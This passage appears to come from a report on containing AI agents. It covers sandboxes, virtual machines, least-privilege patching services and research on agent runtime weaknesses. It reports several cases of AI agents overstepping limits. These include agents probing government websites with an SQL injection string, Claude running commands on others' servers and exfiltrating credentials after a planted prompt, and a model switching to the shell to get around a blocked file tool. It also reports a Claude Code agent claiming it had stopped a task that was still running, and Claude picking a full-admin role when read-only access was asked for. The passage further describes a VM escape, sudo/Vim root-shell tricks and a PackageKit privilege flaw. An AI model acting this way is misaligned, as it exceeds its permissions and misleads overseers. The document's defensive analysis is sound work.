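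The Pentagon also bars its staff from using Claude, according to 凤凰网, as part of a wider dispute with Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal judge found the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). A week later, a Pentagon official said the designation still stood, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The dispute has little bearing on the security problem, because an approved agent from another company would have had the same access with the same credentials. Anthropic pointed WIRED to its usage policy, which forbids unauthorised attempts to bypass login checks and monitoring.

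Later coverage seems to have added little. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) repeated the allegations on 1 November, still attributing them to WIRED. No official finding appears to have followed by early December.

### What former officials and experts expected

In August 2026, about two months before WIRED's report, Nextgov/FCW, a publication on US government technology, interviewed former officials and security experts around the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences. Most thought a federal agency could suffer a breach like Hugging Face's.

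Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, thought such a breach might start with authorised work. An agent testing an agency's defences could move into a neighbouring system outside the test. A former federal chief information officer, who spoke anonymously, compared this to putting a hunting dog in the yard and said it was "probably best to ensure the back gate is closed."

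Ellen Boehm of the security company Keyfactor put the odds of a comparable federal incident at "seven out of 10", but the estimate is hard to use because the article gives no time frame or method for it. Many of those interviewed work for companies that sell security products and have some interest in agencies being worried. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency who called the Hugging Face breach an "inflection point", sits on OpenAI's board.

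Michael Leland of Island, which makes a browser for businesses, thought civilian agencies outside national security were especially exposed, because many lack the staff and infrastructure and have not spent years building containment. If he is right, the Pentagon is one of the better defended parts of the government, which makes the NIPRNet allegations more worrying if they are true. Strong outer defences do little against an agent that an authorised person has brought inside.

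The people Nextgov/FCW interviewed largely agreed that agents have not made existing security practice obsolete. The agent at Hugging Face found exposed systems, stole credentials and moved between connected machines, as human intruders have done for years. It differed mostly in speed and persistence. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said that an agent's intrusion would not look very different from one carried out by a script or by a person at a keyboard.

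Separate networks and separate credentials restrict an agent in the same way as a person, which is a reason for some optimism. But an agent's speed gives defenders less time to respond. If they take a day to investigate a strange login, a human intruder may reach a few more machines, while an agent working through the night could try every machine on the network.

Agencies are also starting to connect agents to their own data. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to the federal government, was preparing an event where public employees would build such connections. It planned to use only sandboxes, with no restricted data or live systems. This is a sensible way to experiment, but the connections will carry more risk if agencies later move them to live systems.

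### Agents that probed government websites from outside

Several reports in September and October 2026 described agents misusing government websites. These agents had no account on a government network, so the incidents are quite different from what WIRED's sources allege about NIPRNet.

In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that the largest case involved the US Department of Education, whose civil rights data site received more than 200,000 requests from agents on 17 June. The agents went through a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. Most were apparently looking for school statistics to answer a question from a Google benchmark that tests web research. The question was which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to students reported as victims of racial harassment.

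One request was a crude attempt at a kind of hacking called SQL injection. The site expects a number identifying a state, but an agent sent `1 OR 1=1`. If a badly written site pastes this text into its database query, the query selects rows where the state is 1 or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every row. The attempt failed, and the department found no impact on its website or databases.

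Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, in search of divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them contained an attack, and these apparently failed too. The researchers traced much of the activity at the Department of Education to OpenAI, partly because more than 10,000 requests had a tag beginning with "oai", but they were not confident who ran the agents in the Canadian case. They found no evidence that any agent had obtained information that was not already public.

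OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its models had used public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the company found no use of the commission's credentials or non-public information and no changes to its systems.

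Unlike an agent outside a network, one inside it with an employee's credentials can do a lot without finding a security flaw, and each of its requests looks authorised. The 200,000 requests were a nuisance and a warning about how agents behave under pressure to find an answer, but they put far less at risk than an agent with an administrator's password would.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server. Other cases involved sensitive forms, or data that required a token or a fee to access. Some of the incidents affected federal, state or local agencies, but Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, so it is not clear whether any of the servers belonged to a government. The company called the impact minimal.

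An agent that runs commands on a web server gains very little if the server's account can read only public pages. If the account is root, or holds a key to the internal network, the agent can start moving from that server to other machines, as any other intruder could.

### Do large companies have the same problem?

David Weston, who leads work on the security of agents at Microsoft, told Nextgov/FCW that the government is not a fundamentally different kind of target. The best-documented break-in by an agent happened at a company, which supports his view. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems during internal tests. Banks also run decades-old software, manufacturers also depend on contractors, and a private hospital can't close for a week either. The likelihood of a breach probably varies more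 among agencies than between government as a whole and large companies.

A breach of a government network can expose data that people had no choice but to hand over. They can often choose which companies hold their data, but they can't refuse to give it to the tax authority. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1* describes how a person used AI tools to break into Mexican government networks and reach 195 million taxpayer records at the federal tax authority. The hacker also fed stolen data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's models, which turned it into 2,597 reports on how the servers were set up. The attack shows how much personal data one government can hold and how easily AI can map its servers. A human directed it, so it is not an example of an agent going too far by itself.

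Government networks also hold classified information, and a leak from a military network can endanger people who have never dealt with the contractor responsible. A company can lose trade secrets too, or reveal a lot to a competitor who combines harmless documents, but it mostly risks its own money and its customers' privacy. Foreign intelligence services also have much stronger reasons than business competitors to collect and keep what leaks, even if they can't use it for years.

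Governments also keep records that have no independent copy elsewhere. If an agent corrupts a bank's record of a payment, the other bank and the customer still have their own records. A land registry or a register of births, however, is often the final authority on what it records. An agent with root access to such a system could alter entries and then the logs, and officials might have only the registry's own backups to check them against.

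## Can a sandbox contain an agent that has root inside it?

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and networks a process can reach. Owners often give an agent root inside one because installing software usually requires it and any damage should stay inside. The damage does stay inside if root in the sandbox cannot reach whatever enforces the sandbox, and if the owner has not shared a folder, password or network connection that leads back out. Anthropic's products have failed to meet the second condition more than once.

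### How the barriers work

#### Containers that share the host's kernel

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. On Linux, namespaces give these processes their own process list, folder tree and network, and control groups cap the memory and processor time they can use. The container has no kernel of its own, so its system calls go to the host's kernel.

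Unless someone has mapped the container's user numbers to different ones on the host, root in the container is also user 0 on the host. It could rewrite the firewall's rules file from the earlier example if it could reach it, but that file normally isn't in the container's folder tree. Container services also withhold most capabilities from root. Docker's default list omits the ones for loading code into the kernel and mounting disks, but it includes CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, which lets root ignore file permissions on everything in the container, including any host folder the owner has attached.

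Docker's privileged mode gives root every capability and access to the host's devices. Root can then mount the host's disk and change any file on it, so a privileged container is hardly a barrier. Even an ordinary container shares the host's kernel, whatever its settings, so an attacker who takes over that kernel through a flaw controls both the container and the host.

#### Containers whose root is an ordinary user outside

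A user namespace maps user IDs in a container to user IDs on the host. The entry `0 100000 65536` maps the 65,536 IDs starting at 0 in the container to those starting at 100000 on the host. Root in the container, which has ID 0, is therefore user 100000 on the host, and user 1000 in the container is user 101000.

Suppose the firewall's rules file, owned by the host's user 0 with mode 0644, somehow appears in such a container. When the agent tries to write to it, the kernel compares the agent's host user ID, 100000, with 0 and finds no match. It then applies the last digit of the mode, which allows only reading, and refuses the write. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE doesn't help, because in a user namespace it covers only files whose owners are in the translation table, and the host's user 0 isn't.

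Some container tools that run without root map the container's root user to the host account that started the container. If that account is user 1000, an agent with root inside the container acts as user 1000 on any shared folder. This protects the host's system files, but not user 1000's own documents and keys.

User namespaces also add a risk, because on many systems an ordinary account can create one and be root within it, which gives it access to parts of the kernel that normally only root can use. A flaw in one of those parts can then give the account real root access.

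#### System-call filters

A Linux process can install a seccomp filter, a short program that the kernel runs before carrying out each system call. The filter can allow the call, return an error or end the process. Child processes inherit it, and not even root can remove it from a running process. It can therefore prevent even a root process from loading kernel code or mounting disks.

The filter receives only the system call's number and its raw arguments. A file name arrives as a memory address, which the filter can't follow, so it can't allow access to one file and block access to another. An agent with root inside the sandbox can still do everything the permitted calls allow.

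A stricter design, gVisor, handles the container's system calls in a separate program that imitates much of Linux and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An agent with root in such a container therefore has root privileges only within the imitated system. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, code that Claude executes in the claude.ai chat service runs in gVisor containers on remote servers, and its files last only for the session.

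#### Mandatory access control

SELinux and similar systems can also restrict containers. On Red Hat systems, the container service normally gives each container its own SELinux label. A process that escapes the container keeps that label, and the SELinux policy blocks it from most of the host's files even if it runs as root. The host's kernel enforces the policy, so a serious kernel flaw can defeat this barrier along with the others.

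Desktop agents use lighter sandboxes. Claude Code can run commands under Seatbelt, a macOS sandbox system, or under bubblewrap, which builds a sandbox from Linux namespaces. Commands can read most files and write to the project folder, but by default they have no network access. An agent in this sandbox may therefore be able to read a private key, but the network block stops it from sending the key anywhere. Anthropic introduced the sandbox after finding that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and it reduced the number of prompts by 84%.

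A process outside the sandbox decides whether to run each command inside it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox.

#### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware provided by a program on the host called a hypervisor. An agent with root inside the virtual machine can load code into that kernel, remove its firewall and rewrite its SELinux policy, but none of this changes the host's kernel. To get out, the agent must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated devices, or use something the owner has connected to the virtual machine.

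This makes a virtual machine the best of these barriers for an agent that needs root, though only the parts outside the guest kernel would still protect the host. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for the virtual machine in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Two of them would still work if the agent became root inside the virtual machine, but the guest kernel enforces the other four, so the agent could then turn them off.

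### How shared folders, credentials and networks undo the isolation

In the same May 2026 account, Anthropic wrote that Cowork's virtual machine could access the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". Two months later, researchers at Accomplish AI published SharedRoot, an escape from that virtual machine.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes how an agent with root inside a virtual machine could reach files on the Mac running it. The Mac's file system was attached to the virtual machine with write access. The design relied on only the virtual machine's root user being able to use that access, and the agent ran as an ordinary user. But the agent became root through a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel, and it could then read and write whatever the logged-in Mac user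 could, including login keys and cloud credentials. The researchers estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed.

The reports describe no break in the hypervisor. A virtual machine should contain software that has root inside it, but here a permission check inside the guest protected the host's files. Kernel developers had fixed this flaw in mid-June, so an up-to-date guest would presumably have blocked the route until someone found another flaw.

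In TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the folders the user connected, or at least making the share read-only, and protecting the program that runs the agent's sessions. It says even full root inside the sandbox then "has nothing to land on". That is true if only the connected folders are shared. If the whole disk is still attached read-only, the agent can't damage it but can still copy every key on it. The host, not the guest, has to enforce the read-only setting. Accomplish AI also recommends turning off user namespaces for ordinary accounts.

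Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, according to The Next Web. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but users who ran it locally remained exposed unless they tightened the settings. Felix Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, explains the move in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026). He mentions disk space, battery life and work that stopped when the user closed the laptop, but not SharedRoot. In the new design each session has its own sandbox in the cloud, and the desktop app fetches files from the user's computer when the agent needs them.

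The safety of the user's files now depends on the app checking each request properly. Links are a common way to fool such checks, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it. Anthropic (2026) said in its release notes for 12 November that, for tasks on the user's own computer, Claude now refuses to connect a folder through a link that leads out of a folder already in use.

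A writable shared folder can also cause harm later, when a program outside the sandbox acts on its contents. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, a downloaded project's settings file contained a command, which Claude Code ran at start-up before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An agent confined to a project folder could leave a similar file there, and the owner's other programs could then run the command outside the sandbox.

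#### Credentials inside the sandbox

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's defences by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Training a model to resist instructions in web pages offered little protection here, because the prompt came from the user.

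Blocking either the file or the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft. In Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a token limited to one session, which Anthropic can cancel separately. An agent with root inside the virtual machine could presumably still use the token during the session, but not log in as the user afterward.

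#### The permitted destination

Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its network filter allowed traffic to them. An outside researcher placed a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's access key in the shared workspace. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the upload through because it was going to Anthropic's servers.

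Anthropic concluded that permitting a destination grants access to every function available there. It added a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic and accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Cowork requests look like any others to the server. That placement is a reasonable defense against planted instructions, but a much weaker one against an agent with root inside the machine, unless something outside forces all traffic through an unaltered proxy.

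The November release notes describe restrictions on other sites that follow the same reasoning. In tasks with restricted network access, commands can download code from GitHub but can no longer upload it, and they can fetch packages from several public registries but not publish them.

Closing these routes can make an agent harder to monitor. The isolation that contained the agent in Cowork's virtual machine also prevented companies' security software from inspecting the machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

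### Anderson's three tests

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) judges defences for agents by three tests for a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to a resource. The tests come from a 1972 report that James P. Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

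A prohibition on changing the firewall's rules could take the form of a sentence in the agent's instructions, a few lines of code in its file-editing tool, or a permission that the kernel enforces:

| Where the rule is | Impossible to bypass? | Protected from alteration? | Simple enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | No. The model may not follow it. | No. Text from a web page enters the same input and can override it. | No. Its effect depends on a neural network. |
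| In the file-editing tool | No. The shell can reach the same file. | Only if the agent can't write to the tool's code and settings. | Often. It may be a few lines of ordinary code. |
| In the kernel, for user 1000 | Yes, for every process under that account. | Yes, barring kernel flaws. | Partly. The rule is simple, but the kernel is enormous. |
| In the kernel, for unrestricted root | No. Root is exempt from file permissions. | No. Root can change the permissions or load code into the kernel. | Partly, for the same reason. |

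Moving root into a virtual machine improves the last row, because the hypervisor then protects the host's files and root inside the virtual machine can't alter the hypervisor. SharedRoot lost this advantage because it relied on a check inside the guest to protect the host's files.

Li and colleagues rate sandboxes on the host as passing all three tests. The third test is whether someone can check the policy in advance, which is easier than showing that the whole mechanism is correct. Researchers have shown the latter for seL4, a very small kernel, but nobody has come close for Linux. The rating of hooks, which are checks that intercept tool calls, also seems generous. Li and colleagues count hooks as safe from alteration, but in their experiments all three agents could write to their own settings files once prompts were off. Li and colleagues did not test whether the programs would adopt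 such changes.

### What *Ring-0 by Default* found

Processors have privilege levels called rings. The kernel runs in ring 0, and ordinary programs usually run in ring 3. The title of the October 2026 paper is figurative, since an agent's commands still run in ring 3 and the kernel checks them. Li and colleagues mean that the agent has only one level of authority internally, so a sentence in a downloaded file can lead to an action with all the permissions of the user's request.

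A comparison of agents with 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks, sorted into 19 groups, found that 11 had an equivalent in agents and 65 were missing. Another 26 were degraded, meaning that agents have the function but can get past its safeguard, either because the model doesn't follow an instruction or because a different tool skips the check. The remaining 14 worked differently enough that the usual reasoning no longer applies. Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, such as separate privilege levels, resource limits and records that the agent can't alter.

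These counts give every mechanism the same weight, so a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege boundary. Eighty-four of the verdicts rest only on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. A mechanism listed as "missing" may have a counterpart that they did not find.

Four of the 11 equivalent mechanisms are protections, including sandboxing and virtualisation, and all four work at the boundary between agent and host. The 65 gaps concern what happens inside that boundary, among the files, messages and sessions the agent is allowed to handle, so they do not show that sandboxes fail.

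#### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

Li and colleagues checked 25 of the verdicts by running thirteen experiments on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run used a fresh container without internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed what the agent runtime would block regardless of the model's choices. In others, all three agents used the same real model, gpt-6.1-sol. The researchers judged each result by inspecting the container afterwards rather than relying on the agent's report.

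The most important experiment tested whether an agent could write outside its project folder. In bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked such writes, even when the path contained tricks such as links, but the shell allowed them. A real model given the task used the shell in all five runs, and in four of them it switched to the shell because the file tool had blocked the write. Nobody had planted an instruction or told the model to evade a limit.

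The check was in the tool and did not restrict the shell's process. In bypass mode, a shell command could reach the same path under all three agents. Codex CLI's default mode avoids this weakness because the kernel enforces its sandbox on the process rather than on a single tool.

The other twelve experiments covered a wide range of mechanisms:

| What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Network destinations | Two agents' built-in web tools checked the destination, but shell commands reached an internal machine under all three. |
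| The agent's settings | All three could write to their own settings file in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could do so in a stricter mode too. |
| A second model that approves actions | It blocked the action in all ten tests where its reply failed or never arrived. It also reads text that the agent controls. |
| Saved notes | Notes came back in the model's input in the next session. Deleting the file left a copy in the session record. |
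| Permissions after a restart | The permission mode did not carry over. A scheduled task did in Claude Code. |
| Simultaneous edits | Shell commands could overwrite somebody else's change. A real model avoided this in all 99 valid runs, by rereading the file or adding to its end. |
| False times | A false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs. The agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15. |
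| Forged session records | On resuming, each agent loaded a forged record as a message from the user in eight of eight runs. |
| Fetched content | It stayed in the session record after the task in 15 of 15 runs. |
| Leftover data | The researchers found none in files or processes, but did not examine physical memory. |
| Stopping tasks and identifying senders | Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task whose process was still running. In Codex CLI, a sub-agent could forge the label showing who sent a report. |
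| Memory and secrets | No agent offered a memory limit. A process could read keys held by another process of the same user. |

In all 45 runs, sub-agents could write outside the project folder exactly when their parents could. Of the 25 verdicts, 16 held up, seven became more precise, and two changed from missing to degraded.

The tests with real models used few runs. When all five runs succeeded, the lower end of the researchers' 95% interval was 5 / (5 + 1.96²), or about 0.57, so the true rate could be little better than half. The scripted runs are more informative about the software because a script gets the same result each time. Each finding applies only to the version tested.

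An outer container or virtual machine would deal with several of these faults. If the owner shuts down the whole container, the kernel ends every process in it, including one that the agent wrongly reported as stopped. A network rule outside the container applies to both the shell and the web tool. But no outer barrier can verify whether a message in a resumed session came from the user.

### Four agents under attack

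In May 2026, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues tested four agents of the OpenClaw type in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*: OpenClaw itself; IronClaw, a version designed for security; Nanobot, a deliberately small version; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

They assumed that an attacker could already steer the model, either by messaging the agent or through a malicious skill. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset before every attack, and a monitor in the kernel recorded what the agent's processes actually did. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in up to three tries. The table shows successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent:

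| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over what tools run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
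| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The results in the sandbox row are encouraging. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, let attackers overwrite its program files and collect credentials. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, but once the researchers turned it on, Nanobot blocked all five attacks. The other two successful attacks changed IronClaw's configuration and extracted NemoClaw's standing instructions. Pirch and colleagues attribute both to minor mistakes.

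NemoClaw's container protected the host's credentials and the agent's program files, but every attack on the separation of users and skills succeeded. All users' sessions were in the same container, under the same agent, so an attacker could read them without escaping. On all four agents, one user could extract another's session data, and an attacker could send messages to outsiders.

OpenClaw's developers describe it as an assistant for one trusted operator, so part of its poor score comes from a use they don't promise to protect. That doesn't excuse flaws such as the one in its security audit, which checks skills for a risky programming instruction but recognises only one way of writing it.

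The researchers used recommended default settings where they could, so a careful administrator might do better. They mostly used one open-weight model. When they repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, though some needed different wording.

### Are established controls enough?

Many security professionals think that familiar methods can contain agents. In September 2026, after several agents had broken out of test environments, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), an article on the news site CyberScoop, reported the views of four such professionals. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the incidents seriously but objected to people using them to argue that AI will control everything. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said that companies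 can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though doing so sacrifices some capability and speed.

The other two addressed a more extreme fear. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said that the most capable models can't copy themselves across the internet because they need machines that are effectively supercomputers. Ciaran Martin, who used to head the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin said the warning included no explanation of how the swarm would persist or avoid the police. Both arguments could be correct without making it any safer to give an agent root on an office server, and only Hartman's argument bears on sandboxes.

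Li and colleagues list five problems and argue that no operating-system defence transfers directly to any of them. The agent writes its own log, has no trusted clock, and receives errors as ordinary sentences. A resumed session trusts whatever it loads. The agent also spends money as it consumes tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

Hartman and the paper disagree less than this suggests. Li and colleagues say that an existing defence could work once someone restores the property it relies on, such as a log that the agent can't write to. Old methods can do much to restore these properties for four of the problems. A program outside the sandbox can record every tool call on another machine. Another account can keep and sign the session records, so that the runtime rejects a forged one. The runtime can use the host's clock to check whether a certificate is valid or a change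 freeze has ended. A spending limit at the model provider stops a runaway bill.

These remedies have to be built for each agent, and the experiments suggest that the makers of popular agents had not built most of them. They are also easy to get wrong. Anthropic reports that hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters held up across its products, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself.

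Errors in ordinary language are harder to deal with. A conventional program receives an error code from a fixed list, and its programmer has already decided how it should respond to each code. An agent reads an error message and partly bases its next action on it, so anyone who controls the message can influence what the agent does. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach afterwards, but doesn't make the message any more trustworthy. Li and colleagues propose that the runtime handle errors before the model reads them. If the runtime passed on only a fixed code, no one could insert instructions into the message, but the agent would lose details it often needs to fix the fault.

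## How can an agent do administrative work without being given root?

A sandbox protects a system by keeping the agent away from it, so it doesn't help when the agent's job is to change that system. Installing a security patch on a live server, for example, requires replacing files that belong to root. The program that replaces them needs root's powers, but the agent can decide when to run that program without having those powers itself.

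### A patching agent that also deletes the logs

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents. The version from the Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that uses an agent to install patches and gives it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider tells the agent to patch every device and, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent can delete the logs no matter who asks.

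An administrator might instruct the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested such an instruction on three models, with 150 cases and five attempts at each. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. This figure is harsh because it counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming the agent would grant its own request. But the models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting that should minimize variation, five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

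Removing the permission is more dependable. Suppose a government agency installs four patches a month on each of its 200 servers. An agent with a root shell on every server could do this work, but it could also delete every log on them.

### One request instead of a shell

In a safer design, the agent runs under its own account, which has no sudo rights and no access to a container service. It can read patch announcements and installation reports. To install a patch, it sends a request to a small privileged service on another machine. The request contains a patch number and a server's name, with no room for a command, a file path or an option. The service then works through six steps:

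1. It checks the agent's credential and looks up the patch number in a list that the agency's security staff maintain. Each entry gives the package's version, the servers that may receive it, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents.
2. It checks that the server is due for this patch and that the time is within maintenance hours.
3. It orders a snapshot, a copy of the server's disk at that moment.
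4. A small root program on the server fetches the package from the agency's own store and compares its hash with the one on the list.
5. If the hashes match, the root program installs the package and tests whether the server still works.
6. The service records the result on a separate log machine and returns a short code to the agent.

The insider can still ask the agent to delete the logs, but none of the requests the agent can make would delete them. The insider can also ask it to install the patch, but that does little harm because the security staff have already approved the patch for that server.

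With four patches and 200 servers, the agent can make only 800 different requests in a month, and the agency wants all 800. A misled agent could still send them in a bad order or not send them, so the service should report overdue patches. It should also refuse any version older than the one installed, because the agent could otherwise bring back an old flaw by requesting last year's approved version.

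The agency could let the agent write shell commands and have a program check them, but a command can refer to the same file in too many ways for the program to catch them all. In Jing's tests, attackers disguised their commands with relative paths, shortened file names, environment variables and Python's own file functions. A program that checked the text of commands let through 43.6% of the disguised attacks that could run. A version that accepted only structured requests let through 22.2%, though that was four of only 18 cases. Jing's structured requests also covered many operations, whereas the patching service accepts only one.

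The service controls all 200 servers, so an attacker who takes it over gains as much as they would from root access to all of them. The agent should not be able to log in to the machine that runs the service, and the service's code should be short enough for one person to read in full. Jing's system, which does much more, has 1,635 lines of code.

Conventional patch management software already does most of these six steps. The agent is useful for the work around them, such as reading announcements, scheduling restarts and finding out why an installation failed.

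### Sudo rules that permit more than they seem to

An agency that doesn't want to write a service might use sudo, which can limit an account to particular commands. In an example from the sudo rules manual that Arch Linux publishes, an operator account may run listed commands for backups, printing, stopping processes and shutting down the machine, plus anything in one directory. If an agent with these rules could write to that directory, it could put its own program there and run it as root.

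Text editors are also a risk when run through sudo, because they can start other programs as root. In *Mastering Linux Security and Hardening*, Tevault (2025) opens a file with Vim through sudo and types `:!ls`, which runs `ls`. Typing `:!bash` instead would normally open a root shell. A rule that lets an agent edit one configuration file with Vim through sudo therefore gives it root access to the whole machine.

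Sudo's `noexec` setting is meant to stop a permitted program from starting others. The manual's example applies it to programs for reading text. According to the manual, the setting won't effectively constrain a user who is allowed to run every command through sudo. It also doesn't work for a package manager, which has to start other programs. If the agent is allowed to run the package manager with any arguments, it can build a package whose installation script runs any commands the agent chooses, then install that package as root.

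A workable sudo rule lets the agent run a single script that is owned by root and accepts only a patch number. The rule can also include the script's hash, so that sudo won't run an altered copy. But such a script is effectively a privileged service and needs the same checks.

Programmers also write overly broad rules in their agents' settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as Python with any arguments. Allowing Python this way is nearly as broad as allowing every command, because a Python program can run any command.

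### When the privileged service has a flaw

Many Linux systems already have a service like the agency's. PackageKit runs as root and installs software for ordinary users after a separate component checks that they have permission. In April 2026, Deutsche Telekom's *Pack2TheRoot (CVE-2026-41651)* (2026) disclosed a flaw in PackageKit that let any local user install packages without authorisation and so become root.

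PackageKit skips the permission check if a request has a flag marking it as a simulation, since a simulation changes nothing. An attacker could request a simulated installation, then immediately send a second request without the flag. PackageKit ignored the second request as out of order, but only after saving its flags. When PackageKit then ran the installation, it used the saved flags, which didn't mark it as a simulation, and installed the package.

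The vulnerable versions go back more than 12 years. Deutsche Telekom's security testers found the flaw with the help of Claude Opus, after noticing that a Fedora computer had installed a package without requiring a password. An agent running under an ordinary account could have used the flaw to become root within seconds, so the agency has to keep patching the existing services on its servers as well as its own.

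PackageKit checked one thing and then did another. Jing made a similar mistake in an early version of the system, which approved a description of an action without checking the file that would run. In two of seven tests, an attacker could swap the file after approval and delete a protected decoy. Jing then tied each approval to the file's exact bytes and had the system recheck them just before running the file, and all seven attacks failed. In the agency's design, the hash comparison in step 4 makes this check. The root program must also prevent the agent from changing the file between the comparison and the installation.

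Testing revealed four defects in Jing's system that reviewing the design had missed. One defect made the system refuse every request of certain kinds, which looked like extra security in the overall figures.

### Credentials that expire

The agent shouldn't have a permanent credential for the privileged service. At the start of each stage of a rollout, the agency can issue a token that names one patch and one group of servers and expires after 30 minutes. With four patches a month, each rolled out in three stages, the agent would have a working token for six hours a month, or less than 1% of the time. An expired token copied from the agent's files would not give anyone access to the service.

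A token can also be tied to its holder. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that issues short-lived tokens, each limited to one subtask and valid only for the agent that received it. Anyone who stole a token and used it from another machine would fail the identity check.

Token expiry doesn't protect against planted instructions that take effect while the token is valid. It also does little if the agent can get a new token whenever it asks, so the patch schedule or a person should trigger each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task, not to a lasting agent identity, and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more.

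The agent shouldn't choose its own level of access. Anthropic reports that when someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check blocked it.

Temporary root is a much weaker safeguard than a temporary token for one task. An administrator might give an agent root for an hour to deal with an emergency. In that time, the agent could create another account with root's powers or schedule a job that runs as root every night, and either would remain after the hour ended. If an emergency requires root, a person should watch the session, and someone should compare the server with its snapshot afterwards.

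### Rollout, snapshots and logs

The service makes each patch available to five servers first, then to 50 in total, and finally to all 200. Software companies call a small first stage a canary release. If a faulty patch breaks the first five servers, the other 195 are unaffected. The service has to enforce the stages, because an agent that was only told to start with five could start with 200. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) notes that operations staff generally remain accountable for carrying out a release and reversing it.

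It is better to choose the first five servers from each main type of server than to pick them at random. If ten of the 200 servers run an old database that the patch will break, five servers picked at random have only about a 23% chance of including at least one of those ten. By the 50-server stage, the chance is about 95%.

Waiting between stages also leaves some servers unpatched for longer. If the agency waits two days after each of the first two stages, 150 servers keep the old flaw for four days. If attackers are already using the flaw, it may be safer to shorten the wait and risk a faulty patch.

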